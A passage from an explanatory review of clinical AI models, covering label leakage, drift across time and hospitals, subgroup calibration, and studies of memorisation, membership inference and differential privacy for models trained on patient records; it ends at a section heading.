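A general-purpose model can also turn a record, written out in words, into a list of numbers. Researchers then train a simple classifier on those numbers with labelled outcomes. In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, general-purpose models used this way performed about as well as CLMBR on Stanford's tasks, without any pretraining on private records. On UK Biobank, the method was significantly better than CLMBR for some tasks, which the researchers attribute partly to its ability to handle codes that CLMBR's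 vocabulary lacks.

Event models seem to be more accurate when there are no labels and the outcome is years away. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) compared an event model, RAVEN, with MedGemma-27B, a medical language model from Google. Neither had been trained on the tasks. RAVEN scored higher than MedGemma on all six conditions at two years, including dementia (0.789 against 0.620) and heart failure (0.857 against 0.736), although the result for pancreatic cancer was too uncertain to support a conclusion. With labels, a fine-tuned BERT model did slightly better than RAVEN on four of the six conditions.

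*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tested newer general-purpose models on reasoning over EHRs. Averaged across four kinds of answer, Opus 5 scored 0.703, GPT-5.5 0.687 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.666. These scores show that current models still make many mistakes with records, but not whether a note-trained model would make fewer.

### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair test would start with two copies of one recent open-weight model. Researchers would continue training one copy on a hospital's notes and the other on the same amount of other text. They would then fine-tune both in the same way on full-length notes, first with 100 labelled examples, then with 10,000 and finally with all they have. Any difference in accuracy would come from the extra training on notes rather than from the model's size, its design or the effort put into it.

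The test should also include the best commercial model, given the same notes and a few solved examples in the prompt. If that model doesn't provide its probabilities, the researchers should ask it for a numerical risk, as Turtel's team did with GPT-5, instead of estimating the risk from ten yes-or-no answers. The test should include XGBoost too, because a language model that can't beat it is hard to justify. The patients should come from a later period than any of the training data, and some should come from a hospital that supplied none of that data.

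Comparisons of the two kinds of model should test finding facts in notes as well as predicting outcomes. The clinical models' lead at interpreting short passages dates from 2023, when they were compared with GPT-3. A current general-purpose model may well be better than they are at this kind of task, even if fine-tuned note models are still better at predicting readmissions.

If the version trained on notes led only when labels were scarce, most hospitals would do better to spend on labels. If it still had a clear lead with all the labels and beat the commercial model, pretraining on notes would be worth paying for, at least at a large hospital. Jiang and colleagues plan to let trusted researchers submit models to ReMedE without seeing the notes, which would make much of this comparison possible at NYU.

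## Does accuracy hold in live use, in other hospitals and for all patient groups?

Most of the scores so far come from old records, usually at the hospital that trained the model. In live use, the patients are new and the record holds only what staff have entered by the time they need the prediction. Jiang and colleagues report that NYUTron's AUROC for readmission fell from 0.841 on notes picked at random from the same years as the training data to about 0.80 on notes from the following months and 0.787 in live use.

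### Information that arrives too late

Diagnosis codes are a common source of information leakage. Staff knew about the invented heart failure patient's kidney injury on her first day, but coders assigned its code, N17.9, after she had gone home. In a research dataset, that code looks like any other fact about her stay. If she had died, the dataset might also include a code for cardiac arrest, and a model predicting her death would receive both codes even though coders assigned them after her death.

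To measure how much diagnosis codes reveal about the outcome, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained simple models on MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital using only the codes from the same stay. The best model had an AUROC of 0.976, well above the 0.921 that the event model ETHOS reached on MIMIC-IV with far more information. Cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the most influential codes, but predicting death is of no use to doctors once a patient is brain-dead. One model also relied on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea. The researchers suspect that staff record such minor problems mainly when a patient is otherwise stable.

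A review of 100 highly cited prediction studies based on MIMIC found that 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission. Of these, 37 used that admission's diagnosis codes, which are assigned after discharge, although MIMIC's documentation warns against this. The codes may have improved some of the 37 studies' results only slightly, since a code for a condition such as long-standing diabetes records what doctors already knew on arrival. But readers can't tell how much of a published score depended on information that became available only later.

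Ramadan and colleagues recommend giving the model only what the EHR had stored by the time of the prediction. Curiosity's separate markers for taking a blood sample and receiving its result follow the same principle. Hospitals also flag diagnoses as "present on admission", but coders add these flags after assigning the codes, so codes from earlier admissions are usually safer to use.

Notes can leak information too, because a doctor may start an admission note on arrival and finish it days later. Beaulieu-Jones, Villamar and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes*, report that about 5% of MIMIC-III's admission notes were not final before the event in the mortality task. Even this small share could matter a great deal. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die, and that a model has an AUROC of 0.80 on notes finished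 in time. If doctors finished 50 of the 1,000 notes after a death, and those notes reveal it, the AUROC becomes:

(50 × 1.00 + 50 × 0.80) ÷ 100 = 0.90

If the 5% applies only to the notes of patients who died, the AUROC rises to just 0.81.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that notes are poorly suited to predicting events in the near future. In their study, they counted a seizure as a recurrence only if it came at least a week after the first. Lang1's mortality test on Boston data has a greater risk of including notes written after the outcome, because Jiang and colleagues kept admission notes written up to 120 hours after arrival. That cut-off alone would not exclude a note written after a patient died on the third day. NYUTron's live readmission test avoided late notes because the software made each prediction when the doctor signed the discharge note. NYUTron's mortality predictions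 have not been tested live.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also criticise NYUTron's limit of 512 tokens per note. In half of the notes in their own study, it would remove about half of the text or more, possibly including the doctor's whole plan for the patient. The limit is more likely to reduce NYUTron's accuracy than to inflate its reported score, as leakage can, because its developers tested it on shortened notes as well. Lang1's developers reply that full-length notes made no significant difference, but their check, described earlier, did not include fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether the limit affects them.

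### Change over time

Hospitals introduce new treatments, note templates and codes. American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth version of the international diagnosis codes in October 2015, and Covid-19 had no code until 2020. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that switching versions can also change how staff use the codes. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues worry that the model itself could change the notes, because doctors might learn to write in ways that produce the prediction they want, for example to justify an expensive treatment.

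A random split of old records can't show whether a model stays accurate on later patients, because the training and test notes come from the same months. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested ClinicLLM, a version of NYUTron that predicts readmission from the admission note instead of the discharge note. Its AUROC was 0.769 on a random split and 0.736 on new patients from the second half of 2021.

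Some of that gap probably comes from the model's familiarity with the text rather than any change in the hospital. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was between 2.1 and 2.4 for the random test notes at the four hospitals and about 3.0 for the later notes. The researchers attribute the difference to the later patients being new and absent from the pretraining notes. A random split can therefore overstate accuracy even at a hospital where nothing has changed.

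The remedy is to test on a later period, which for NYUTron gave a good forecast, within 0.02 of the live result. Lang1's developers set a harder test by holding back notes from 2024, which they used for their main results, as well as notes from June to December 2021. By 2024, the labelled discharge notes used to fine-tune Lang1 to predict readmission were at least two and a half years old, so its good results suggest that labels of that age can still be useful.

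Accuracy can also stay almost unchanged for years. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (Chen, Rajaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to find cases of self-harm in the short notes that nurses write when patients arrive. It combines a general language model with a simple classifier, and was not pretrained on hospital records. The team developed it on notes from 2012 to 2017 at the Royal Melbourne Hospital, where its AUROC was 0.985 for those years and 0.981 for 2018 to 2022. Quarterly results, with the same threshold throughout, showed no large decline.

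Accuracy is probably more stable when a model finds something a nurse has just written down than when it forecasts what will happen to a patient. NYUTron's accuracy fluctuated from month to month, so a hospital using such a model would need regular scores like the quarterly ones from Melbourne, not just one good result before launch.

### A different hospital

Models learn from a hospital's routines as well as from its patients' illnesses. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite research in which the timing of a white blood cell count predicted three-year survival better than the result did. Doctors who order the test at an unusual hour are probably worried about the patient. At a hospital that runs the test on everyone each morning, the timing would be much less informative.

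The best-known failure of this kind involved a conventional prediction model. Hundreds of American hospitals had the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system supplied with Epic's record software, and many were already using it when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63 across about 38,000 hospital stays. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had it.

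ClinicLLM gave uneven results even within one health system. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on notes from all four NYU hospitals, then a separate copy for each hospital. The table shows results on the later notes. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, so 0 is perfect.

| Hospital | Notes for fine-tuning | AUROC, shared copy | AUROC, local copy | Calibration error, shared copy | Calibration error, local copy |
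|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

All four hospitals had supplied training notes, so this was not an external validation. At Hospital 4, the shared copy of the model had an AUROC of 0.709 on notes from the training years, so most of the loss of accuracy there appeared with the later patients.

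Hospital 4's figures are also uncertain. If it supplied the same share of the later notes as of the fine-tuning notes, the test there had about 440 notes and 60 readmissions, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.04 for the AUROC. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 0.709 to 0.512, but it could explain much of the 0.06 gained from local fine-tuning. The better calibration at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4 is a stronger reason to fine-tune locally. The researchers also tried fine-tuning Hospital 4's copy of the model on more than 100,000 notes that resembled the hospital's own, nearly all from the other hospitals, but its AUROC was no better than chance.

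Lang1 did well on a longer move, from New York to Boston. A copy fine-tuned on NYU's readmission labels scored only 0.012 lower on MIMIC-III than a copy fine-tuned on MIMIC-III itself. This is encouraging, given that the Boston notes are older and come from critical care patients. But AUROC measures only ranking. About 11% of the NYU patients returned within 30 days, compared with 6% in the Boston data, so probabilities that were right in New York would tend to be too high in Boston. A hospital can correct for this by adjusting the odds, which are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning:

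corrected odds = original odds × (0.06 ÷ 0.94) ÷ (0.11 ÷ 0.89)

A predicted risk of 30% then becomes 18%. The correction works only if the two hospitals differ in their readmission rates and in nothing else that affects the prediction.

Event models also have to cope with hospitals recording different things. In *PULSE-ICU*, Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) trained a model of intensive care on 951 kinds of event from MIMIC-IV, but the outside datasets they tested it on had only 34 to 47. Without retraining, its average AUROC on those datasets was about 0.65. On HiRID, a Swiss dataset, its AUROC rose to between 0.812 and 0.861 after fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled data, about 300 stays. The improvement from so little data suggests that the model had already learned something useful about illness but needed to adapt to how the new hospital records it.

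Zhang (2026), in *Bridging the EHR Divide*, pretrained event models on insurance records from nearly 4 million people in Taiwan, then fine-tuned and tested them on MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset. For death within 90 days, the AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.924 after pretraining on the Boston data and 0.888 without pretraining. For readmission, the three approaches were within 0.012 of each other. Pretraining on foreign records can therefore be nearly as good as local pretraining. But every version was fine-tuned on many American labels, so the study doesn't show that a hospital could use a Taiwanese model without fine-tuning it. Delphi-2M's Danish test is better evidence on that, because its developers did not retrain the model.

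A model can behave differently in a new hospital even if its AUROC is unchanged. Chen and colleagues' self-harm system had an AUROC of 0.985 at the Royal Melbourne and at Sunshine Hospital, across the city, but its precision fell from 0.840 at the Royal Melbourne to 0.710 at Sunshine. Self-harm was rarer at Sunshine, at 1.06% of visits compared with 1.37%, but this alone would have lowered precision only to about 0.80. The system also flagged healthy patients' notes and other unrelated visits more readily. It raised about 890 false alarms at Sunshine, compared with about 520 if the false-alarm rate had matched the Royal Melbourne's. Training the final classifier on Sunshine's notes raised precision to 0.805 but lowered recall from 0.846 to 0.771. A hospital in this position may need only a new threshold, which takes much less work than a new model.

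### When the patients differ and the model is sound

A model's AUROC can fall at a new hospital even if it estimates every patient's risk correctly. In an invented example, each patient's true risk of readmission is either 5% or 35%, and the model always gives the correct figure.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 5% risk | 500 | 100 |
| Patients with a 35% risk | 500 | 900 |
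| Readmitted | 200 | 320 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Nearly all of Hospital B's patients are at high risk, so the model has few easy comparisons to get right. Someone looking only at the AUROC would conclude that the model had failed there.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose a way to separate the two explanations. They used records from five Dutch hospitals of patients who had received a new heart valve through a catheter. They trained a simple statistical model on data from four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it at the fifth, and repeated this with each hospital as the outside one. The model did worse than in its internal test at four of the five. The researchers then gave more weight to the outside patients who resembled the training patients. This reduced or removed the gap between the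 outside and internal results at three of those four hospitals. The gap largely remained at the other, where the model itself may be at fault.

The researchers used an autoencoder to judge how unusual a patient is. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress each training patient's data and rebuild it. It rebuilds data from unfamiliar patients badly, so a large error indicates that a patient is unlike the training patients. Developers can send the autoencoder to another hospital without sending the training patients' records.

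If the model will be used only at the original hospitals, a drop in accuracy caused by unfamiliar patients elsewhere matters little. To use the model, an outside hospital would need to retrain it or withhold predictions for the patients least like those it was trained on. The Dutch study judged similarity from a short list of measurements, such as age and kidney function. Judging it from clinicians' notes would probably be harder, because two doctors can describe the same patient very differently.

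### Differences between groups of patients

Rahman and colleagues also broke down ClinicLLM's results by type of patient. The table shows some of these groups, all tested on the later notes.

| Group | AUROC | Calibration error | Readmission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | 0.764 | 0.22 | 11.2% |
| Government insurance | 0.652 | 0.22 | 20.3% |
| Self-pay | 0.778 | 0.38 | 6.3% |
| Aged 18 to 35 | 0.808 | 0.26 | 8.5% |
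| Over 60 | 0.648 | 0.22 | 20.0% |
| Low burden of chronic illness | 0.748 | 0.25 | 9.4% |
| Severe burden of chronic illness | 0.581 | 0.19 | 33.0% |

The model was least accurate at ranking patients by risk in the groups most likely to return to hospital. These groups overlap, since many people over 60 have government insurance and several chronic illnesses. Part of the reason may be that, as at Hospital B, patients who are all at high risk are hard to tell apart. The weakness still matters because nurses who can phone only a few elderly patients need to know which ones to choose.

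Self-pay patients have the highest AUROC of any insurance group but also the worst calibration. If about 6.3% of those in the test were readmitted, a calibration error of 0.38 means the model gave them an average risk of between 32% and 44%, at least five times too high. Their AUROC is also unreliable because the group is so small. They made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning notes, and the same share of the later notes would be about 160, with ten readmissions. The standard error of the AUROC would then be about 0.09, too large to conclude that the model ranks risk best in this group.

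A single overall score can completely hide this kind of error. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 discharged patients a readmission risk of either 10% or 40%. In one group of 900 patients, these risks are correct. In the other group of 100, the model gives 50 patients a risk of 10% and 50 a risk of 40%, but their true readmission rates are 30% and 70% respectively.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
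|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average predicted risk | 20% | 25% | 20.5% |
| Returned | 20% | 50% | 23% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The AUROC is almost the same in both groups, and the overall calibration looks acceptable. But if nurses phone everyone with a predicted risk of at least 25%, they will miss 50 patients in the smaller group whose true risk is 30%. Reporting the AUROC for each group would not reveal this, so a hospital has to compare predicted and observed rates within each group. It also has to publish the number of outcomes behind each comparison so that readers can judge how certain the comparison is.

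Published results for the other NYU models do not rule out such a problem. According to Rahman and colleagues, NYUTron was less accurate for Black patients and for people over 80, and least accurate in the internal medicine department. For ClinicLLM, the difference in AUROC between Black and white patients was only about 0.01. Lang1's developers report that it predicts readmission better than chance in every group, with "moderate variation" between them, and that it is well calibrated overall. Beating chance is a low standard, and a model can be well calibrated overall and still make large errors in a small group.

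### When the recorded outcome is wrong

These checks treat the recorded outcome as the truth, but records can miss more outcomes in some groups than in others. Suppose two groups of patients are discharged, one well insured and one poorly insured, and 200 of every 1,000 patients in each become ill enough to need hospital care again. In the well-insured group, all 200 return. In the poorly insured group, half stay at home because of the cost or go to a hospital that doesn't share its records. The recorded readmission rates are then 20% and 10%. A model trained on these records will predict half the risk for the poorly insured group, and it will pass a calibration check because the test data have the same gap. Nurses who use the predictions to decide whom to phone will then call fewer of the patients who have the most trouble getting care.

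Recorded readmissions alone don't show whether the 6.3% readmission rate among NYU's self-pay patients arose in this way or because those patients were healthier.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a gap in one hospital's records. In the two years after a first seizure-like episode, 14% of patients at Boston Children's Hospital had a recorded diagnosis of status epilepticus, a life-threatening prolonged seizure. In a national database of insurance claims, the figure was 25%. The researchers point out that patients with status epilepticus usually go to the nearest emergency department, and the Boston hospital's records would not include a visit elsewhere. A model trained on those records could therefore underestimate the risk of status epilepticus for children who live far from the hospital.

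Unequal care can also affect the notes a model receives. In the same study, neurologists' notes predicted further seizures better than discharge summaries did. One explanation the researchers offer is that trainees in general paediatrics often write the summaries, so the neurologists' notes contain more specialist insight. If so, predictions may be less accurate for children who never see a specialist, though the study did not test this.

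Coded records have similar gaps. Zheng notes that a missing laboratory test often means a clinician thought it unnecessary, and that staff may record a diagnosis only when billing requires it, so a disease can seem more common under one insurer than another. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, emergency patients may have a code only for the complaint that brought them in, while ward patients also have codes for their chronic illnesses.

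Researchers can check some labels against measurements. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* compares codes with laboratory results for seven conditions, including kidney injury and anaemia, in patients from a Canadian children's hospital and from Stanford. This check works only for patients who had the test. Insurance claims can show readmissions to other hospitals, but not illnesses for which patients never sought care. A hospital could find these illnesses by phoning a random sample of discharged patients from each group and asking whether they had needed treatment and gone without it.

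## Can a model reveal the records it was trained on?

A model memorises when it retains details of particular training records, beyond general patterns. This threatens privacy if a user can extract those details. ClinicLLM predicted the wording of notes better when its pretraining data included the same patients, which suggests that it had retained something from their individual records.

A model can guess correctly about a patient without having memorised that patient's record. If it predicts diabetes from a drug list that includes insulin, it reveals nothing about its training set, because it would predict the same for any patient on insulin. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder example. A model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but it should not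 draw on a person's training record to predict tuberculosis when the 36-year-old it is given has only high blood pressure and knee pain. The strict test is whether the prediction would change if developers left that person's record out of the training data.

Memorisation can lead to three kinds of disclosure.

| Disclosure | What an outsider already has | What the outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of text or events | The beginning of a record | More of the same record, perhaps including names |
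| Disclosure of a sensitive attribute | A few facts about a person | A hidden diagnosis, such as depression |
| Detection of membership | Some or all of a person's record | That the person's data helped to train the model |

Knowing that a person's record was in a model's training data can reveal a diagnosis. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work. Anyone who detects a person's record in its training data learns that the person has cancer. Finding a record in NYUTron's training data reveals little more than that someone was once a patient at NYU Langone.

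### Tests on models of clinical text

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT encoders trained on clinical notes from MIMIC-III. MIMIC's curators had removed the patients' names, so the researchers inserted invented names into the notes and checked whether the models linked each name to that patient's illnesses. Simple probes identified a patient's illnesses no better than a list of the most common illnesses did. Attempts to tell which names had appeared in the notes performed close to chance, and an attempt to generate text from a model was inconclusive.

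This is fairly reassuring about encoders such as ClinicalBERT, but the researchers warned that stronger methods or larger text-writing models might reveal more. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have since found measurable leakage from models of clinical notes, up to 7% in some cases. Smaller models and those trained to fill gaps in text tended to leak less than larger text-writing models.

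*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested decoder models by giving them the start of a training document and comparing their continuation with the original. One of the models, Me-LLaMA, is a version of Llama 2 trained further on clinical notes and medical papers. For MIMIC-III notes, 15.32% of its continuations matched the original for at least 30 tokens in a row, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2 itself.

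Some of this difference probably comes from standard phrases that Me-LLaMA could also produce for a note it had never seen. The researchers read 400 long matches between the output of another model, Meditron, and the guidelines it was trained on, and found that 192 were the same website disclaimer. Testing Me-LLaMA on notes left out of its training would show how much of the text it had memorised.

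The same team got a more worrying result with Yale hospital records. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to diagnose patients, using 10,000 records that still contained identifying details. The model's first-choice diagnosis was right for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6% before fine-tuning. But in 10,000 outputs it also reproduced 3,192 identifying details from the training records, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. The researchers' example of a name is a doctor's signature, so the total doesn't show how many patients an outsider could identify.

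De-identifying the records first would have prevented much of this, but probably not all. In 200 outputs that overlapped with the training records, the researchers found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed. Most were minor (23 gave only the patient's sex). They also found 98 items that aren't usually considered identifiers but that a patient might want to keep private, such as a history of drug use or a family member's death.

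Detecting whether a record was in the training data has proved harder. Nemecek and colleagues tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about coded records from MIMIC-IV, on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from outside it. The test relied on the model's tendency to assign higher probability to answers it was trained on. Its AUROC was 0.539, where 0.5 is chance. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 100 of the outside pairs, it correctly flagged 146 of the training pairs. Rewording the questions made almost no difference, so an outsider would not need their exact wording to run the test.

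### Tests on event models

An event model might reveal private information when it continues a patient's timeline, even though it has no sentences to repeat. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested this with EHRMamba2, an event model trained on MIMIC-IV. They gave the model a patient's age, either alone or with the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record, and left out any code directly related to the sensitive diagnosis they were testing for. They flagged a patient if that diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the simulated continuations.

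| Hidden diagnosis | AUROC with age only | AUROC with 50 codes | Patients flagged with 50 codes | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health condition | 0.604 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% |

When given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody. Its higher scores when given 50 codes may reflect ordinary medical prediction. For one patient, it predicted HIV after a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the researchers accepted this as a reasonable inference. They were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of futures. But heavy drinkers fall more often, so this could also be an inference.

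To investigate such cases, the researchers changed the patient's age and kept the other codes the same. If the model had memorised one patient's record, a small change in age should stop it predicting the diagnosis. In the two cases they describe in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which suggests that it had learned a general pattern.

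The other tests also found little evidence that the model reveals training records. The generated futures that best matched real patients' records consisted mostly of common laboratory tests with normal results. A membership test on 10,000 samples found no significant difference between training patients and others. A classifier could not recover sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal summaries of patients.

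A random marker can separate memory from prediction more cleanly. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at Imperial College London that used the records of 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV. The researchers added a randomly chosen marker, A or B, to the end of each patient's timeline. They then trained an event model on these timelines and tested whether it gave the correct marker a higher probability than the other.

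Insulin in a patient's record makes a diabetes diagnosis more likely, but nothing in a medical history makes marker A more likely than marker B. A model that has learned only medicine will therefore pick the right marker half the time. If it does better for patients in its training data, it must have memorized which marker went with a particular history. The researchers also gave markers to patients outside the training data, to check that the test itself wasn't producing false signs of memory.

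| Model | AUROC, training patients | AUROC, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| At its most accurate | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| End of training | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Overfitted model, 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The researchers deliberately overfitted the last model by training it on so few patients for so long that it memorised their records. Its near-perfect score shows that the audit can detect strong memorisation, so the full model's low scores are not due to a broken test.

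The full model memorised only a little. At its most accurate, it gave the correct marker an average probability of 50.4%, compared with 98.5% for the overfitted model. The training settings imply that it had gone through the records several hundred times by then, far more often than Epic's Curiosity went through its data. But Curiosity has about 87 times as many parameters, and larger models tend to memorise more, so this result doesn't show how much Curiosity memorised.

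Stibbe and colleagues also tested a matching model, trained without markers, for leaks of clinical information. When reconstructing 100 tokens of a timeline, it got less than one more token right for training patients than for others. In a separate test, they used 300 training patients and 300 other patients, all with depression, and gave the model just enough of each history to single out one patient. At its most accurate, the model predicted depression in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the others.

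The depression test could have missed some memorisation, because the prompts were short and the simulated future might have ended before the point where the diagnosis appears in the record. The markers are sensitive to memorisation, but they don't show that anyone could extract a diagnosis.

### What a weak average means for one patient

An average close to chance can hide a few badly exposed patients. Suppose that a membership test can always detect a share p of the training patients and can only guess about the rest. Its AUROC is then:

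AUROC = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5

If 100 of 10,000 patients are fully exposed, the AUROC is 0.505. A developer could easily report this as no better than guessing, despite the loss of privacy for those 100 patients.

By the same formula, the marker audit's 0.549 could mean that about 10% of patients were fully exposed, but the audit's other results make this very unlikely. The model gave the correct marker a probability above 55% for some patients and the wrong marker a probability above 55% for others. The first group's share of all patients was only 3.6 percentage points larger than the second's. If 10% of patients had been fully exposed, the difference would have been about 10 points. Most of the leakage was therefore spread thinly across many patients. For a typical patient, the model's answer would be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, but the average does not rule out a serious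 leak for someone with an unusual record.

Averages from different studies are also hard to compare. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) examined four models that generate artificial patient records. The developers of all four had reported a membership test, but each used a different method, and one method ignored the order of events.

To measure the risk to individuals, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets, using a random half of the patients each time. For every record, they compared the confidence of the models that had trained on it with the confidence of those that had not:

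AUROC for one record = Φ((m₁ − m₀) ÷ √(s₁² + s₀²))

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence scores when the record was in the training data, m₀ and s₀ are the same measures when it was not, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If both standard deviations are 1, a gap of 0.1 between the means gives an AUROC of 0.53, and a gap of 3 gives 0.98.

Every dataset had a small group of highly exposed patients, even where the average was close to chance. These models classified images, heart tracings or emergency records and did not generate text, so the size of the group may differ for language models. But the study is strong evidence that developers should report the risk to each patient as well as the average.

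Patients who differ from most others in the data were often the most exposed. A model can learn about a common illness from thousands of patients' records, but about a rare one from only a few. In emergency records from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC, the most exposed 1% contained 126% more records from patients on Medicaid (US insurance for people with low incomes) than expected from their share of the data, 31% more from Black patients and 18% more from patients with cancer.

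Some patients remained exposed when the test used only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Someone who has only these facts could learn much more from the model than someone who already has the patient's full record.

Patients with many records are more likely to be exposed, since detecting any one record is enough. If each record independently had a 1% chance of being detectable, a patient with 20 records would have an 18% chance of having at least one detectable record. Similar notes from repeated admissions could raise the risk further by exposing the model to the same facts many times.

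Larger models exposed more patients. In a set of skin images, the share of patients with an AUROC of at least 0.95 rose from zero with the smallest model to one in ten with a much larger one. The larger model had also trained on millions of ordinary photographs and received more detailed images, so its size may not explain the whole increase.

Memorisation can also harm patients when nobody is trying to extract records. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, found that a model's predictions for a patient can change if it was trained on that patient's earlier records. For example, if a model was trained on several normal heart tracings from a woman who later has a heart attack, it may give the heart attack a lower probability than it would for an identical tracing from a patient who wasn't in its training data.

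Training on a patient's earlier records usually changed a model's later predictions for that patient only slightly, and often changed few of them. In emergency records, it significantly changed a conventional model's predictions for 2.25% of later visits and a neural network's for only 0.12%. But across the datasets, models became less likely to detect conditions that were new since the earlier records. They also looked too accurate for patients whose health had not changed, so a hospital's own tests could overstate their accuracy.

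The researchers did not test language models, but the problem could affect any hospital that trains a model on its own notes and then uses it on the same patients, as NYU did with NYUTron. De-identification makes the problem harder to fix because the hospital may no longer know which returning patients were in the training data.

### What protection costs

Removing duplicates requires little computation, and Li and colleagues recommend it to reduce the repetition of standard text, but it can't remove the similarity between ten separate notes about one patient's heart failure. Training on the same notes 20 times, as Lehman's team did for Clinical-T5, also brings back much of the repetition that deduplication removes.

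Developers can also stop training early. In the Yale study, a second model was most accurate after seven passes through the records, when 7.53% of its continuations contained a 30-token match. After ten passes, it was less accurate and 11.61% of its continuations contained a match. Stopping at seven passes therefore limited memorisation without sacrificing accuracy, but memorisation had already begun to climb by the third or fourth pass, while the model was still becoming more accurate.

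Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a model. For two training sets that differ by a single record, and for any set of possible training results:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. During training, the software limits each record's influence on the model's weights and adds random noise.

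Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the training data. If we ignore δ, access to the model could raise that to at most 73% when ε is 1 and 99.8% when ε is 6. The guarantee at ε = 6 is therefore very weak in theory, although real tests usually find much less leakage than the limit allows.

In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) measured how much differential privacy reduces performance on MIMIC-III discharge summaries. They trained 1-billion-parameter models to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes, using three methods with differential privacy and one without. The table gives an F1 score pooled across all the codes.

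| Method | F1, ε = 2 | F1, ε = 6 | Membership AUROC, ε = 6 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.565 | 3 hours |
| Direct private training | 0.258 | 0.304 | 0.499 | 5–10 hours |
| Learning from larger private models | 0.217 | 0.330 | 0.498 | 38–49 hours |
| Training on privately generated notes | 0.220 | 0.222 | 0.504 | 14–15 hours |

ε does not apply to the first row. Even the best private model lost more than a third of the F1 score, and a hospital would struggle to justify using it for coding. The average membership signal fell from weak to undetectable, but the researchers did not report the effect on the most exposed patients, who have the most to gain from private training.

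Other tasks may suffer less. *PrivMedChat* (2026) reports that a chatbot's perplexity fell from 37.3 to 20.0 after ordinary training on medical conversations, and to between 24.3 and 25.3 after training with differential privacy, so the private versions kept roughly 70 to 75% of the improvement. A fluent general model may need little further training to hold a conversation, whereas assigning codes depends on details in the notes that the added noise can obscure.

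The differential privacy guarantee usually covers each record rather than each patient. If ε is 1 for each note, it is 10 for a patient with ten notes, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless. In tests with ε set to 1 per record, Knolle and colleagues found that some patients were more exposed than the limit for a single record allows. They recommend applying the limit to each patient's records together, which would normally require more noise and so reduce accuracy further.

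### Two release policies for ClinicalT5

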